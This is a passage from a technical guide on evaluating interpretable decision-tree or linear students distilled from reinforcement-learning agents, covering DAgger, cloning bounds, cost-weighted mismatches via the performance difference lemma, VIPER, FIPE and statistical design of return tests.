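Ross and colleagues also prove that, given enough rounds (roughly in proportion to the horizon), DAgger finds a student whose error on the states it visits is close to ε_N. This is the smallest average error that any single student of the permitted kind could have had on all the states collected. The proof assumes unlimited episodes in each round and a loss function that is bounded and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The usual way of growing a decision tree doesn't meet the condition on the loss, so DAgger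 lacks this guarantee for trees, though it is still a sensible procedure.

A tree with few leaves may also be unable to match the agent both on the states the agent visits and on the other states that earlier students visited. In that case, DAgger may give up some agreement on the agent's states to gain some on the others. This is reasonable if the tree will replace the agent, but not if it is meant to explain how the agent normally behaves. An evaluator should therefore test an explanation on the agent's states, even if DAgger produced it. The effect on return is a separate question, which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues studied in a large comparison of cloning and DAgger.

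### When cloning avoids the quadratic loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that researchers have overstated the disadvantage of cloning. Part of their argument gives evaluators a useful measurement. Let M be the chance that an episode contains at least one mismatch, and let R be the largest total reward that an episode can earn, with totals never below zero. Then

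J(agent) − J(student) ≤ R × M.

If both policies are deterministic, M is the same whichever one is in control, because their paths coincide up to the first mismatch. An evaluator can therefore estimate M from the agent's episodes alone. In the worked case without recovery, M is 0.63 and R is 100, so the loss can't exceed 63 steps, and the actual loss is 37. If 10 of the agent's 1,000 episodes contain a mismatch, the student should lose no more than about 1% of R, apart from sampling error. I wouldn't expect a small tree to do that well on a long task, but when one does, the share of episodes without a mismatch is much better evidence about return than the share of matching steps.

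Foster and colleagues then ask how small cloning can make M. They fit the student by minimising the log loss, the sum of log(1/p) over the recorded steps, where p is the probability that the student gives to the agent's action. With n episodes from the agent, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

J(agent) − J(student) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of different students that the method can choose from. The horizon T does not appear, but this depends on several conditions:

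- The agent is deterministic.
- One of the possible students is identical to the agent.
- The student uses the same parameters at every step, so log |Π| doesn't grow with the horizon.
- R stays fixed as episodes get longer. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with the horizon.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound starts from a given error rate per step and allows for the worst arrangement of errors. Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, training on whole episodes makes the harmful arrangements unlikely.

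In their experiments, the copies had the same network architecture as the agent. With rewards scaled to keep R fixed, the copies' shortfall did not grow noticeably with episode length on a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

A decision tree with a dozen leaves almost never satisfies the second condition, since it can't be identical to a neural network. For that case Foster and colleagues give a bound, for cloning that minimises mismatches, of order

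R × T × (log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_apx),

where ε_apx limits the error rate per step of the best available student on the agent's states. More data shrinks the first term in the brackets and leaves the second alone. They say that this dependence is tight in general, so the horizon is back, and with R = T the loss can again be quadratic. It disappears only under a stricter condition, that some available student produces nearly the same distribution of whole episodes as the agent. The optimistic result is therefore of limited comfort for the students that people most want to read.

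Randomised agents are also harder to copy. If every step can earn a reward, the number of episodes needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even when one of the students is identical to the agent. The number grows only linearly if no single action changes the agent's expected return by much.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, when the class contains the agent, no method of querying the agent during training beats cloning in general. But they construct a two-step task where DAgger does much better. The agent's first action follows a complicated random rule, and its second action corrects for the first. Cloning needs many episodes to learn the first rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and still succeed by learning the correction. A small tree might benefit in the same way on a real task, but they acknowledge that their example is artificial.

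With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the student almost never matches the agent exactly, so M is close to 1 and the bound based on it is useless. It matters more whether small errors grow. Suppose the system's distance from the agent's path is multiplied by a at every step, and each action error then adds e. The distance never exceeds 10e if a is 0.9, but it reaches about 138,000e after 100 steps if a is 1.1.

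*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), by Simchowitz and colleagues, proves that cloning can run into the second situation even in systems that damp disturbances on their own. The proof assumes that the agent and the student are both smooth and deterministic, and that the student learns only from the agent's records. The student's error when it controls the system can then exceed its error on the agent's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result doesn't apply if the agent's records are spread widely enough, or if the student's actions jump, depend on history, or are random to a degree that varies sharply with the state. A linear map is smooth, so it can have this problem. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its error may still grow in the same way.

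### When the agent is a poor reference

Testing on the student's states assumes that the agent's actions there are a useful standard for judging the student. However, the agent was trained mostly on states that its own policies reached. If the student drives the car into a ditch, the agent's network will still output an action, but it may not have learned to act sensibly there.

In states where the agent chooses poor actions, a model meant to explain the agent must still predict those actions, but a model meant to replace it may perform better by disagreeing with it.

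Recent work on language models measures how an expert's guidance changes in states created by a student. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In on-policy distillation, which resembles DAgger, a small model (the student) writes text and a larger one (the expert) assesses each token. These students are not interpretable, but the same question about the reference policy arises for students that are.

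In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters begin solutions to problems from a mathematics competition and a model with 32 billion finish them. The more the small model wrote, the less often the large model finished correctly. The fitted curve for the success rate falls from an upper limit of 0.75 to a lower limit of 0.41. After they trained the small model by on-policy distillation, the limits were 0.77 and 0.23. For a handover after 14,000 tokens, the curves give success rates of about 0.48 before training and 0.31 after. Liu and colleagues caution that they have only two snapshots of the training.

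The decline may occur because the large model gives worse guidance in unfamiliar text, or because the small model has reached a position that is hard to recover from. Measuring success after the handover doesn't show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues also tracked the large model's confidence, the probability it gives its most likely next token. Confidence fell along the small model's text and stayed much higher along the large model's own text, which supports the first explanation. But confidence is an imperfect sign of good guidance. When they rewarded the small model too heavily for keeping the large one confident, it tended to write repetitive text that raised confidence without solving the problem.

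*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,048 texts written by a student model and found that a larger model's predictions became more spread out at later positions. The share of texts in which every token so far had been among the larger model's top choices also fell quickly. The growing spread is better evidence that the larger model becomes less reliable on the student's text, because the share would fall even if tokens landed outside the top choices at a low, constant rate. At one token in 1,000, only 37% of texts would still meet the condition after 1,000 tokens.

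Liang and colleagues' training results agree with this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on different lengths of its own text and averaged its scores on mathematics and programming tests. The average was 32.8 after training on the first 128 tokens, 40.1 on the first 1,024, 38.3 on the first 2,048, and 37.2 on complete texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Late feedback apparently helped little or did slight harm, although differences of two or three points between training runs could partly be chance.

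An evaluator can apply the handover test to a tree by sampling states from the student's episodes, putting the agent in control from each one, and recording its return. Where the agent does well, its action is a reasonable standard for the student. Where it does badly, the evaluator can try other actions from the same state in the simulator to see whether success was still possible. Agreement on the student's states is easier to interpret if the evaluator reports it separately for states from which the agent can and can't succeed.

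### Episodes are the unit of evidence

An evaluator should always split the data by whole episodes, but this keeps near-copies of the test states out of the training set only if the episodes differ. Dahlin and colleagues also tested their method on CarRacing, a driving game in which the policy sees an image of the track. For each of three tracks, they recorded ten episodes and held out a random 10% of the data, but they don't say whether they split it by episode or by step. The deeper trees were almost perfect on the held-out data, and some of the other models were perfect. But the car started from the same point each time, on a fixed track. The three datasets had 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 samples, all multiples of ten, as ten identical episodes would produce. If the episodes were identical, either way of splitting would have tested the models on images they had already seen. Varying the starting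 points or keeping one track for testing would have avoided this.

DAgger uses validation data to choose one student from many rounds, and the best of many scores is probably partly due to luck. The final agreement should therefore be measured on new episodes that were not used to fit or choose the student.

To estimate how much correlation widens the margin of error in one long record, the evaluator can use the first-order autoregressive model, in which the correlation between scores k steps apart is ρᵏ. For a mean over N steps, the number of independent observations that would carry about as much information is

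N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent steps (10,000 × 0.1 / 1.9). At 95% agreement, the standard error is then about 1 percentage point instead of 0.2. The relevant correlation is between the match scores (1 or 0 at each step), which may be lower than the correlation between the states.

This model assumes that correlation fades with time. If some starting positions are harder for the student than others, scores in the same episode stay correlated however far apart they are, and 526 is too optimistic. Resampling whole episodes handles both cases without a formula. With 50 test episodes, the evaluator draws 50 at random with replacement, computes the agreement, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. Resampling single steps treats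 them as independent and gives an interval that is too narrow.

Resampling fails when the student makes no mistakes in the test, because every resample then scores 100%. With n independent error-free episodes, the 95% upper limit on M is about 3/n by a standard rule. So 100 perfect episodes of the cart task still allow mismatches in 3% of episodes, and therefore a loss of up to 15 of the 500 points. Recording longer episodes may not help much. Foster and colleagues note that the standard guarantee for cloning improves with the number of episodes but not with their length, because the steps within an episode depend on each other.

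### Randomised policies and continuous actions

Counting matches works for deterministic policies with a short list of actions. For randomised policies, the evaluator can compare the probabilities in each state by their overlap,

overlap(s) = Σ min(π_agent(a | s), π_student(a | s)),

summed over the actions a and then averaged over the test states. It equals the ordinary match score when neither policy is random. For the agent that pushes left with probability 0.9, an exact copy has an overlap of 100% and a student that always pushes left has 90%. Comparing sampled actions ranked these two the wrong way round.

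Sometimes the evaluator has only the agent's recorded actions, not its action probabilities. The average log loss still works, but a perfect score is not zero. For this agent, an exact copy scores 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and a student that pushes left with probability 0.7 scores 0.44. The student that always pushes left has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes. A tree whose leaves each hold a single action has the same problem, so the overlap is more practical if the probabilities are available.

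The evaluator must also decide which version of the agent to test against. Many agents choose actions randomly during training to explore, then act without randomness in use. Foster and colleagues trained a walking agent that outputs a normal distribution over actions, but they always used the mean action when collecting data, so a student of that agent should be compared with the mean.

For continuous actions, the evaluator can report the average size of the difference between the two policies' actions, in the action's own units or as a share of its range. The largest differences also matter, because a single sharp turn of the wheel can end a driving episode. The average signed difference matters too, because errors in the same direction build up, while alternating errors partly cancel.

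If evaluators count a match whenever the difference is within a tolerance, they should base that tolerance on the task. A car heading one degree off course at 30 metres per second drifts sideways by about half a metre every second, so even a one-degree tolerance could let the car drift into the next lane within a few seconds if nothing corrects it.

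## Weighing disagreements by their later cost

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, imagine a learner that copies an expert driver along the edge of a cliff. If the learner drives off the cliff, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on the expert would just go straight. Suppose the learner drives off at step 5 of 100 but does what the expert would do at the other 99 steps. It then agrees with the expert on 99% of the states it visits. Another learner that stays on the road, but steers slightly differently at 20 steps where the difference is harmless, agrees on only 80%.

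Counting mismatches, even on the student's own states, can therefore mislead. The evaluator also needs to know how much return each mismatch loses, and that loss may appear many steps later.

### The costs add up to the lost return

Suppose the student is in state s at step t. The cost of its action there is

cost_t(s) = Vₜ^agent(s) − Qₜ^agent(s, student(s)).

This is the agent's advantage for the student's action, with the sign reversed. The performance difference lemma says that these costs, added up over the states the student visits, equal the return it loses:

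J(agent) − J(student) = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ^student(s) cost_t(s).

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. It is also Lemma 2.1 in the paper by Bastani and colleagues. The handover argument in the previous section charged every mismatch the same worst-case price u, whereas the lemma charges each one its actual cost. For a task without discounting, the proof takes three steps:

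1. Let the student run, and call its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By the definition of the action value, the cost at step t is, on average, Vₜ^agent(sₜ) − rₜ − Vₜ₊₁^agent(sₜ₊₁).
2. Add the costs over the episode. The value of s₁ enters with a minus sign at step 0 and a plus sign at step 1, so it cancels. The same happens to every later value up to the last.
3. The value after the last step is zero, so only V₀^agent(s₀) minus the student's rewards remains. Averaged over episodes, this is J(agent) − J(student).

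Discounting multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the version for tasks without a fixed end, where discounting shrinks the leftover value towards zero.

The near-fall in the cart task is a simple check of this weighting. The student's one wrong push loses 400 − 2 = 398 points, which is the difference between the agent's 500 points and the student's 102. On the next step neither push can save the pole, so the student's choice there loses no points.

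The agent's advantage is calculated as if the agent takes over after the student's action, although the student stays in control. The lemma shows that this doesn't distort the total, because any later mistake by the student has its own term in the sum.

In the earlier example without recovery, the student disagreed with the agent on about 37 of its 100 steps. Only the first mismatch in an episode reduces the return, because there is none left to lose afterwards. An average episode contains 0.63 first mismatches, which lose about 59 steps each, and more than 36 later mismatches that don't reduce the return.

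The evaluator has to sum over the states the student visits. Applying the same cost formula to the agent's states gives an estimated loss of 50.5 steps in this example instead of 37, because the agent's episode continues after each would-be mistake and the sum can count the same lost steps more than once. The estimate can also be far too low if the student makes its worst mistakes in states the agent never visits. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a likely case in LunarLander. As cloned rule lists became finer, they agreed more with the agent on held-out states, but at every resolution the lander flew into the ground, with returns between −467 and −240.

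An evaluator who has only the agent's states can use the student's values instead. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves the lemma in this form, with the best possible policy in the agent's place:

J(agent) − J(student) = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ^agent(s) [Qₜ^student(s, agent(s)) − Vₜ^student(s)].

Each term is now what the student would gain by taking the agent's action once and then carrying on by itself.

### A student that agrees nine times out of ten and earns nothing

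Bastani and colleagues built a small task in which counting mismatches ranks two students the wrong way round. It has a row of states, and the size of the row, the horizon and one reward depend on two constants, k and α. With k = 9 and α = 0.5, the horizon is 30 and the task looks like this:

```
-9 <- -8 <-> -7 <-> ... <-> 0 <-> ... <-> 7 <-> 8 -> 9
 0     |                  start                    29.5
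       v
     prize
      30
```

The actions are left, right and down. Reaching state 9 earns 29.5, reaching the prize earns 30, and the episode then ends. It also ends, with no reward, if the policy leaves state −9 or tries an action that isn't available. The best policy goes left eight times and then down. Even from state 8, the best policy can reach the prize in 17 moves, which leaves enough time for either student below.

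| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| Mismatches with the best policy | 1 in 10 steps | 9 in 10 steps |
| Cost of the mismatches | 30 in state −8 | 0 in each of states 0 to 7, and 0.5 in state 8 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The student that always goes left makes its only mistake in state −8, where it walks past the prize. The other student goes the wrong way from the start, but for eight steps the agent could still turn round and collect the full 30. It loses return only when it steps from 8 to 9. In both columns the costs equal the lost return, as the lemma requires.

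The paper's appendix gives the best action in every state, so a reader can check these counts against the graph. The paper gives the two mismatch rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, which would be 1/30 and 29/30 here, but that doesn't match the graph. The rates from the graph are 1/30 and 9/30 if the 20 idle steps after the end count as agreement, or 1/10 and 9/10 if those steps are excluded. The ranking is the same in every case, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

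A longer row makes the contrast more extreme. With k = 99, the student that always goes left agrees with the best policy on 99% of its steps but loses all 300 points.

### How VIPER uses the cost

Bastani and colleagues' method for training trees, VIPER, is the version of Q-DAgger that they adapted to decision trees. Ordinary tree-building software expects one right label per example, and it has no place for a separate cost for every possible action. VIPER therefore gives each state a single weight,

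w(s) = V^agent(s) − minₐ Q^agent(s, a),

which is the most that one wrong action could lose there. The algorithm is DAgger with one extra step. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new dataset from all the pairs of state and action collected so far, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s). The agent controls the first round of episodes, and the latest tree controls each later one.

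A critical state is one where a wrong action loses much of the future return. VIPER often samples the near-fall, which has a weight of 398, and never samples the almost upright pole, which has a weight of 0. The tree's few leaves can then go to other states.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with unweighted DAgger on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

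| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's because VIPER concentrates on critical states. But weighting doesn't always help. In a later comparison by Kohler and colleagues, Q-DAgger, which uses weighting, produced the best students on Atari games with object positions as inputs, while plain DAgger did better on MuJoCo's simulated robots. In both groups, even the better method's students did worse on average than the agents they imitated.

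VIPER's weight is also much cruder than the cost in the lemma, because it is based on the worst available action instead of the one the student took. In the counterexample above, every state from −8 to 8 has an action that ends the episode with no reward, so each has a weight of 30. The weighted mismatches total 30 for the student that always goes left and 270 for the one that always goes right, which is the same wrong ranking as before. An evaluator should use the exact cost, as the theorem that separates the two students does.

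Training can also use the exact cost. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) changes how the tree is built. Its method, Dpic, chooses each test to reduce the total cost of the actions in the leaves, so a slightly worse action counts for less than a disastrous one.

### Estimating the cost of one disagreement

A DQN agent already contains a network that estimates the value of every action in every state, so we can estimate how much future reward a disagreement loses by subtracting the value of the interpretable model's action from the value of the agent's action. This estimate may be unreliable because the network learned mostly from actions the agent preferred in states it reached, while a disagreement involves an action the agent would not have chosen, often in a state it rarely saw.

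The cost is also a small difference between two large estimates, so errors in those estimates can distort it. Suppose both pushes are really worth 400, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The agent picks the push with the higher estimate, so the other one appears to cost about 4.5 on average. A hundred harmless mismatches would then add up to a false cost of about 450, more than the real cost of the near-fall. Since this agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, no estimated cost can be negative, and a disagreement counts against the student even when the student's action is better.

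The evaluator can use the lemma to catch such errors by adding up the estimated losses in return over the student's episodes and comparing the sum with the measured gap between the two policies' returns. If the losses total 450 and the gap is 10, the action values are too inaccurate for weighing disagreements. A close match is some evidence that the values are accurate, but errors in different states can cancel out.

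Agents trained by policy-gradient methods often have no action values at all. Bastani and colleagues then use the logarithm of the agent's action probability as a stand-in:

Q(s, a) = log π_agent(a | s).

The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. Once fully trained, such an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), up to a scale factor on Q. If an agent pushes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the formula gives a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between the two actions. But this number reflects how strongly the agent prefers left, and ordinary training can produce a strong preference even where little depends on the choice. A gap of 2.2 might therefore correspond to a loss of 0.1 points or of 398. Li and colleagues use the same assumption in Dpic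 and say that it makes their method applicable to any neural network policy. The stand-in can be computed for any such policy, but it measures the loss in points only if the agent's training roughly matched the assumption.

Viano and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which the student sees the agent's actions but no rewards, values or probabilities. They assume that the true action values belong to a known family of functions, and score the student by the largest loss that any function in the family would give. The real loss can't exceed this figure, but if the family is large, the figure may be too pessimistic to be much use to an evaluator.

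If the evaluator has a simulator that can save and restore its full state, it is safer to measure the cost directly:

1. Run the student until it chooses a different action from the agent, and save the state.
2. Take the agent's action, let the agent finish the episode, and record the return from that point.
3. Restore the saved state, take the student's action once, let the agent finish, and record the return again.
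4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random events, and subtract the average returns.

Ross and Bagnell's method AggreVaTe collects training data in much the same way. It runs the learner up to a random step, tries one action, hands control to the expert, and records the cost of the rest of the episode. In testing, an evaluator can also pick steps uniformly at random from the student's episodes and multiply the average cost per step by T to estimate the total loss. Steps on which two deterministic policies agree need no extra runs, because their cost is zero.

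In the cart task nothing is random after the start, so one run per action is enough if the agent is deterministic. In a random task the price can be high. To detect a difference δ between two average returns, each with standard deviation σ, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs per action. With σ = 10 and δ = 1, that is about 1,570 runs for each action, or 3,140 to find the cost of one mismatch. Delay raises the price because everything random that happens after the action adds noise to the return. If each later step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, σ is 10 when 100 steps remain and 20 when 400 remain. The second case needs about 6,280 runs per action to detect the same difference.

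Shared random numbers can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The evaluator uses the same random events in both runs of a pair, such as the same gust of wind at the same step, so most of the noise cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs falls by a factor of ten, to about 157 per action. The reduction shrinks as the two episodes diverge, because the same gust may help one car and push the other off the road.

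Testing every mismatch this way is rarely practical. An evaluator can use the learned action values to pick out the mismatches that seem to lose a lot of reward and test those in the simulator, along with a random sample of the rest in case the learned values underestimate some losses.

A single-action test can still point to the wrong decision. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can take a short, narrow road between cliffs or a longer, safe one. Suppose the agent takes the narrow road and earns 100, but would earn 90 on the safe one. The student would also earn 90 on the safe road, but it always falls off the narrow one and earns nothing. If the student follows the agent onto the narrow road, the test assigns no loss to that choice and the whole loss of 100 to the later slip. The total is correct, but it doesn't show that the student should have taken the other road. The evaluator can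 find this out by trying each road and letting the student finish. Taking the safe road would raise the student's return from 0 to 90, even though it means disagreeing with the agent.

### Mismatches that cost nothing

Cost weighting is designed to ignore disagreements that don't affect the return, but a tree meant to explain the agent should copy its choices even there. If the agent always pushes left when the pole is upright and the tree pushes right, both may balance the pole equally well, but someone reading the tree would wrongly expect the agent's cart to drift right.

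Viano and colleagues tested how much this can help, although their students were neural networks. They compared cloning, DAgger and two methods that learn through action values, while making the student's network progressively narrower than the agent's. Their own method, which also queries the agent on the student's states, outperformed the others by the most when the student was small. They point out that such students match the agent's return without matching how often it visits each state. This freedom helps a small replacement, but the replacement may describe a different way of doing the task from the agent's.

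Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) make the same objection to VIPER in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that it optimizes reward at the expense of consistency with the agent. This is a little unfair, since VIPER's loss is zero wherever the two policies agree. But where the weight is close to zero, disagreement adds almost nothing to the loss.

The natural remedy is to charge for both. Dpic has a version that minimises

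Σ [−Adv^agent(s, tree(s)) + α × mismatch(s)]

over the agent's recorded states, where mismatch(s) is 1 if the actions differ and α sets the price of a harmless mismatch. On a cart task with a maximum return of 200, this price improved performance as well. With a limit of three nodes, trees trained on cost alone averaged 17.8, and trees trained with the added price averaged 175.7, the same as cloning. At seven nodes the averages were 112.5, 194.0 and 167.8. Li and colleagues chose α by the returns it gave, which flatters their method somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a difference of that size.

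They attribute the cost-only trees' failure to the difference between the states the student reaches and those the agent reaches. Near the upright position, a single push in either direction has almost no later cost if the agent takes over next. A small tree can therefore push left every time with little recorded cost, until the pole reaches angles that rarely appear in the agent's records. At 31 nodes, where the trees could follow the agent more closely, training on cost alone gave the best average, 199.2.

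Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, start from a bound that has the same two ingredients. With rewards between 0 and 1, it says

J(student) − J(agent) ≥ Σₛ d_γ^agent(s) Σₐ π_student(a | s) Adv^agent(s, a) − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

Here d_γ^agent(s) is the discounted number of times the agent visits s, and D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured by summing the differences in their action probabilities. The first term weighs the student's choices by their cost, but only in the states the agent visits. The second term accounts for the student visiting other states.

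The bound is almost useless as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and the factor in front of D² is 495,000. If D is only 0.01, the second term is 49.5. If two deterministic policies disagree in a single state, D is 2 and the term is nearly 2 million. The bound is better understood as a reason to train on both the expected advantage and D. Dispoto and colleagues' method, EXPLAIN, does this by replacing D² with the sum of squared differences in probability over the recorded states. It then adjusts a linear model to raise the expected advantage while keeping that sum small.

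EXPLAIN was tested with six random seeds per task. On a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, its linear student earned a higher average reward, with less variation, than one trained only to match the agent's probabilities. The task was designed so that several numbered actions produced nearly the same force. An explanation that describes forces rather than action numbers can therefore also ignore many of the mismatches between the student's actions and the agent's. On a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, matching the probabilities alone was enough.

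In a third test, on financial trading, the student's weights came close to a simple rule of buying when the best bid was for a larger quantity than the best offer and selling short when it was for a smaller one. Dispoto and colleagues call the student's profits satisfactory compared with the agent's. But they trained the agent for only one round of an algorithm whose first round predicts only the immediate reward, so this test provides little evidence about how disagreements affect later rewards. They also don't report how often the students agreed with the agents in any of the three tasks, so their charts show that the students perform well but not how faithfully they represent the agents.

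Liu, Chen and Tan do report both. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the student's return,

penalised return = U − η(π_agent(a | s) − π_student(a | s))²,

where U is the return from the current step onwards and η sets the weight on fidelity. After each round FIPE compares the new student with earlier ones on a small number of episodes, and it keeps at most ten. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with three marines on each side in one task and eight in another. Each figure below averages ten training runs of 20 episodes. The last row uses a support vector machine, a classifier that is usually harder to read than a tree.

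| Task | Student | Win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | DAgger tree | 77.2% | 71.7% |
| Three marines | VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% |
| Three marines | FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Eight marines | DAgger tree | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| Eight marines | VIPER tree | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Eight marines | FIPE tree | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Eight marines | FIPE support vector machine | 78.8% | 76.9% |

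With three marines, the penalty seems to have improved fidelity a great deal and the win rate somewhat. With eight, FIPE's tree had a win rate 1.2 points higher than DAgger's, but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points even if all the episodes were independent. Liu and colleagues accept that their students can't fully replace the agents.

The four students in the larger battle agree with the agent almost equally often, but their win rates range from under 1% to 79%. VIPER's weighting also clearly failed here, since plain DAgger did far better. Liu and colleagues think VIPER threw away too many useful examples. Its weights may also have been wrong, because their agent used Q-Mix, which learns a score for each unit's actions and combines the scores into a value for the team. A single unit's score is not an expected return, so weights based on those scores would not measure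 lost return.

Liu and colleagues compare methods overall by averaging agreement and a rescaled reward into one number. A student with 90% agreement and half the possible reward then gets the same score as one with 50% agreement and 90% of the reward, although the first explains the agent better and the second would be a better replacement for it. Reporting the two measures separately is more informative, as is reporting agreement separately for critical states and all others. A tree that matches the agent in 99% of critical states and 60% of the rest might do the task well, but anyone using it to predict the agent's ordinary behaviour would often be wrong.

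## Running the student and measuring its return

An evaluator with a simulator can put the student in control, let it finish some episodes, and add up the rewards, rather than predict its return from agreement scores or estimated costs. This closed-loop test gives the most direct evidence that a student can replace its agent. However, the average return depends on how the evaluator sets up the episodes, and it can hide rare failures.

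### Setting up the test

A fair test compares the student with the agent, and with a policy that picks every action at random, under the same conditions:

1. Fix the version of each policy, including whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the likeliest one.
2. Draw a list of starting states and random seeds, say 100 pairs, that nobody used to train or choose the student. A seed is the number from which a simulator generates its random events.
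3. Set the horizon to the length of episode expected in real use.
4. Run all three policies once from each start, with the same seed.
5. Record each return, and whether the episode ended in success, in failure or at the time limit.
6. Subtract the agent's return from the student's for each start, and report the average difference with a 95% interval.

A short limit on episode length can make a bad policy look better than it is. In MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1, a policy that never leaves the valley scores −200 if the limit is 200 steps and −10,000 if it is 10,000. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, shows the same effect for a learning algorithm, whose scores looked higher and less variable with shorter limits.

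Reusing the seeds cancels much of the noise, as it did in the tests of single mismatches. If σ_S and σ_A are the standard deviations of the student's and the agent's returns, and ρ is the correlation between their returns on the same seed, the average difference over n seeds has variance

(σ_S² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Sσ_A) / n.

With both standard deviations at 100, a correlation of 0.8 and 100 seeds, the standard error is 6.3 points, compared with 14.1 for separate seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used shared seeds to compare tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy. Over 22 seeds, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent. Pairing makes the interval wider if the correlation is negative, which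 can happen when the two policies do badly in different situations. The policies should also draw random numbers from a separate generator from the environment's, or a policy that uses more of them will change later events in the environment.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the student is as good as the agent, since a very small test would nearly always produce one. The evaluator should decide before the test how much loss is acceptable. If the limit is 10 points, an interval from −6 to +2 supports replacing the agent, but an interval from −25 to +5 does not, because it includes losses greater than 10 points.

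The evaluator should not keep adding episodes to a fixed-size test until the result looks good, because this raises the chance of a false conclusion. Sequential tests allow repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that works for both returns and success rates. In comparisons of robot policies, it needed up to 70% fewer runs than fixed-size tests.

### Normalised return

A loss of 50 points is serious in one task and trivial in another. To compare tasks, researchers often rescale returns so that the random policy scores 0 and the agent scores 1:

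normalised return = (J(student) − J(random)) / (J(agent) − J(random)).

Suppose the random policy averages 22 steps in the cart task, the agent 500 and the student 450. The student's normalised return is (450 − 22) / (500 − 22) = 428 / 478, or about 0.90. If the student's 100 test returns have a standard deviation of 100, their average has a standard error of 10, and the 95% interval for the normalised return is about 0.90 ± 0.04.

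Subtracting the random policy's return matters most where returns can be negative. If the random policy averages −200 in LunarLander, the agent 100 and the student 50, the student's return is 50% of the agent's before the subtraction and 83% after subtracting the random policy's return from both.

The ratio becomes unstable when the agent is barely better than random. Suppose the random policy averages 95, the agent 100 and the student 98, each with a standard error of 2. The normalised return is (98 − 95) / (100 − 95), or 0.6. If the student's average were one standard error higher or lower, the ratio would be 1.0 or 0.2. The gap between the agent and the random policy is 5 ± 5.5 (95% interval), so the data don't rule out a denominator of zero. In that case the evaluator should report the plain difference between student and agent, −2 ± 5.5 points, instead of the ratio.

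Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe a similar problem with Procgen, a set of 16 games. Researchers often divided scores by those of PPO, a standard algorithm, which let a few games with very large ratios dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling by estimates of each game's lowest and highest scores instead.

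### Episodes, fits and agents

If the claim is about one finished tree, only the episodes vary, and running more of them gives a more precise estimate of its return. If it is about a method for making trees, the evaluator also has to repeat the fitting, because new training data or a new seed can produce a different tree. If the method is supposed to work for other agents trained in the same way, the evaluator has to train several agents too.

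With a agents, f fits per agent and e episodes per fit, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_agent / a + σ²_fit / (a f) + σ²_episode / (a f e).

Suppose the three standard deviations are 30, 20 and 50 points. If one tree from one agent is run for 1,000 episodes, the mean return has a standard error of 1.6 points as an estimate of that tree's return, but 36 points as an estimate of the method's average return. Running ten agents with one tree each and 100 episodes per tree also takes 1,000 episodes, but reduces the standard error for the method to 11.5 points.

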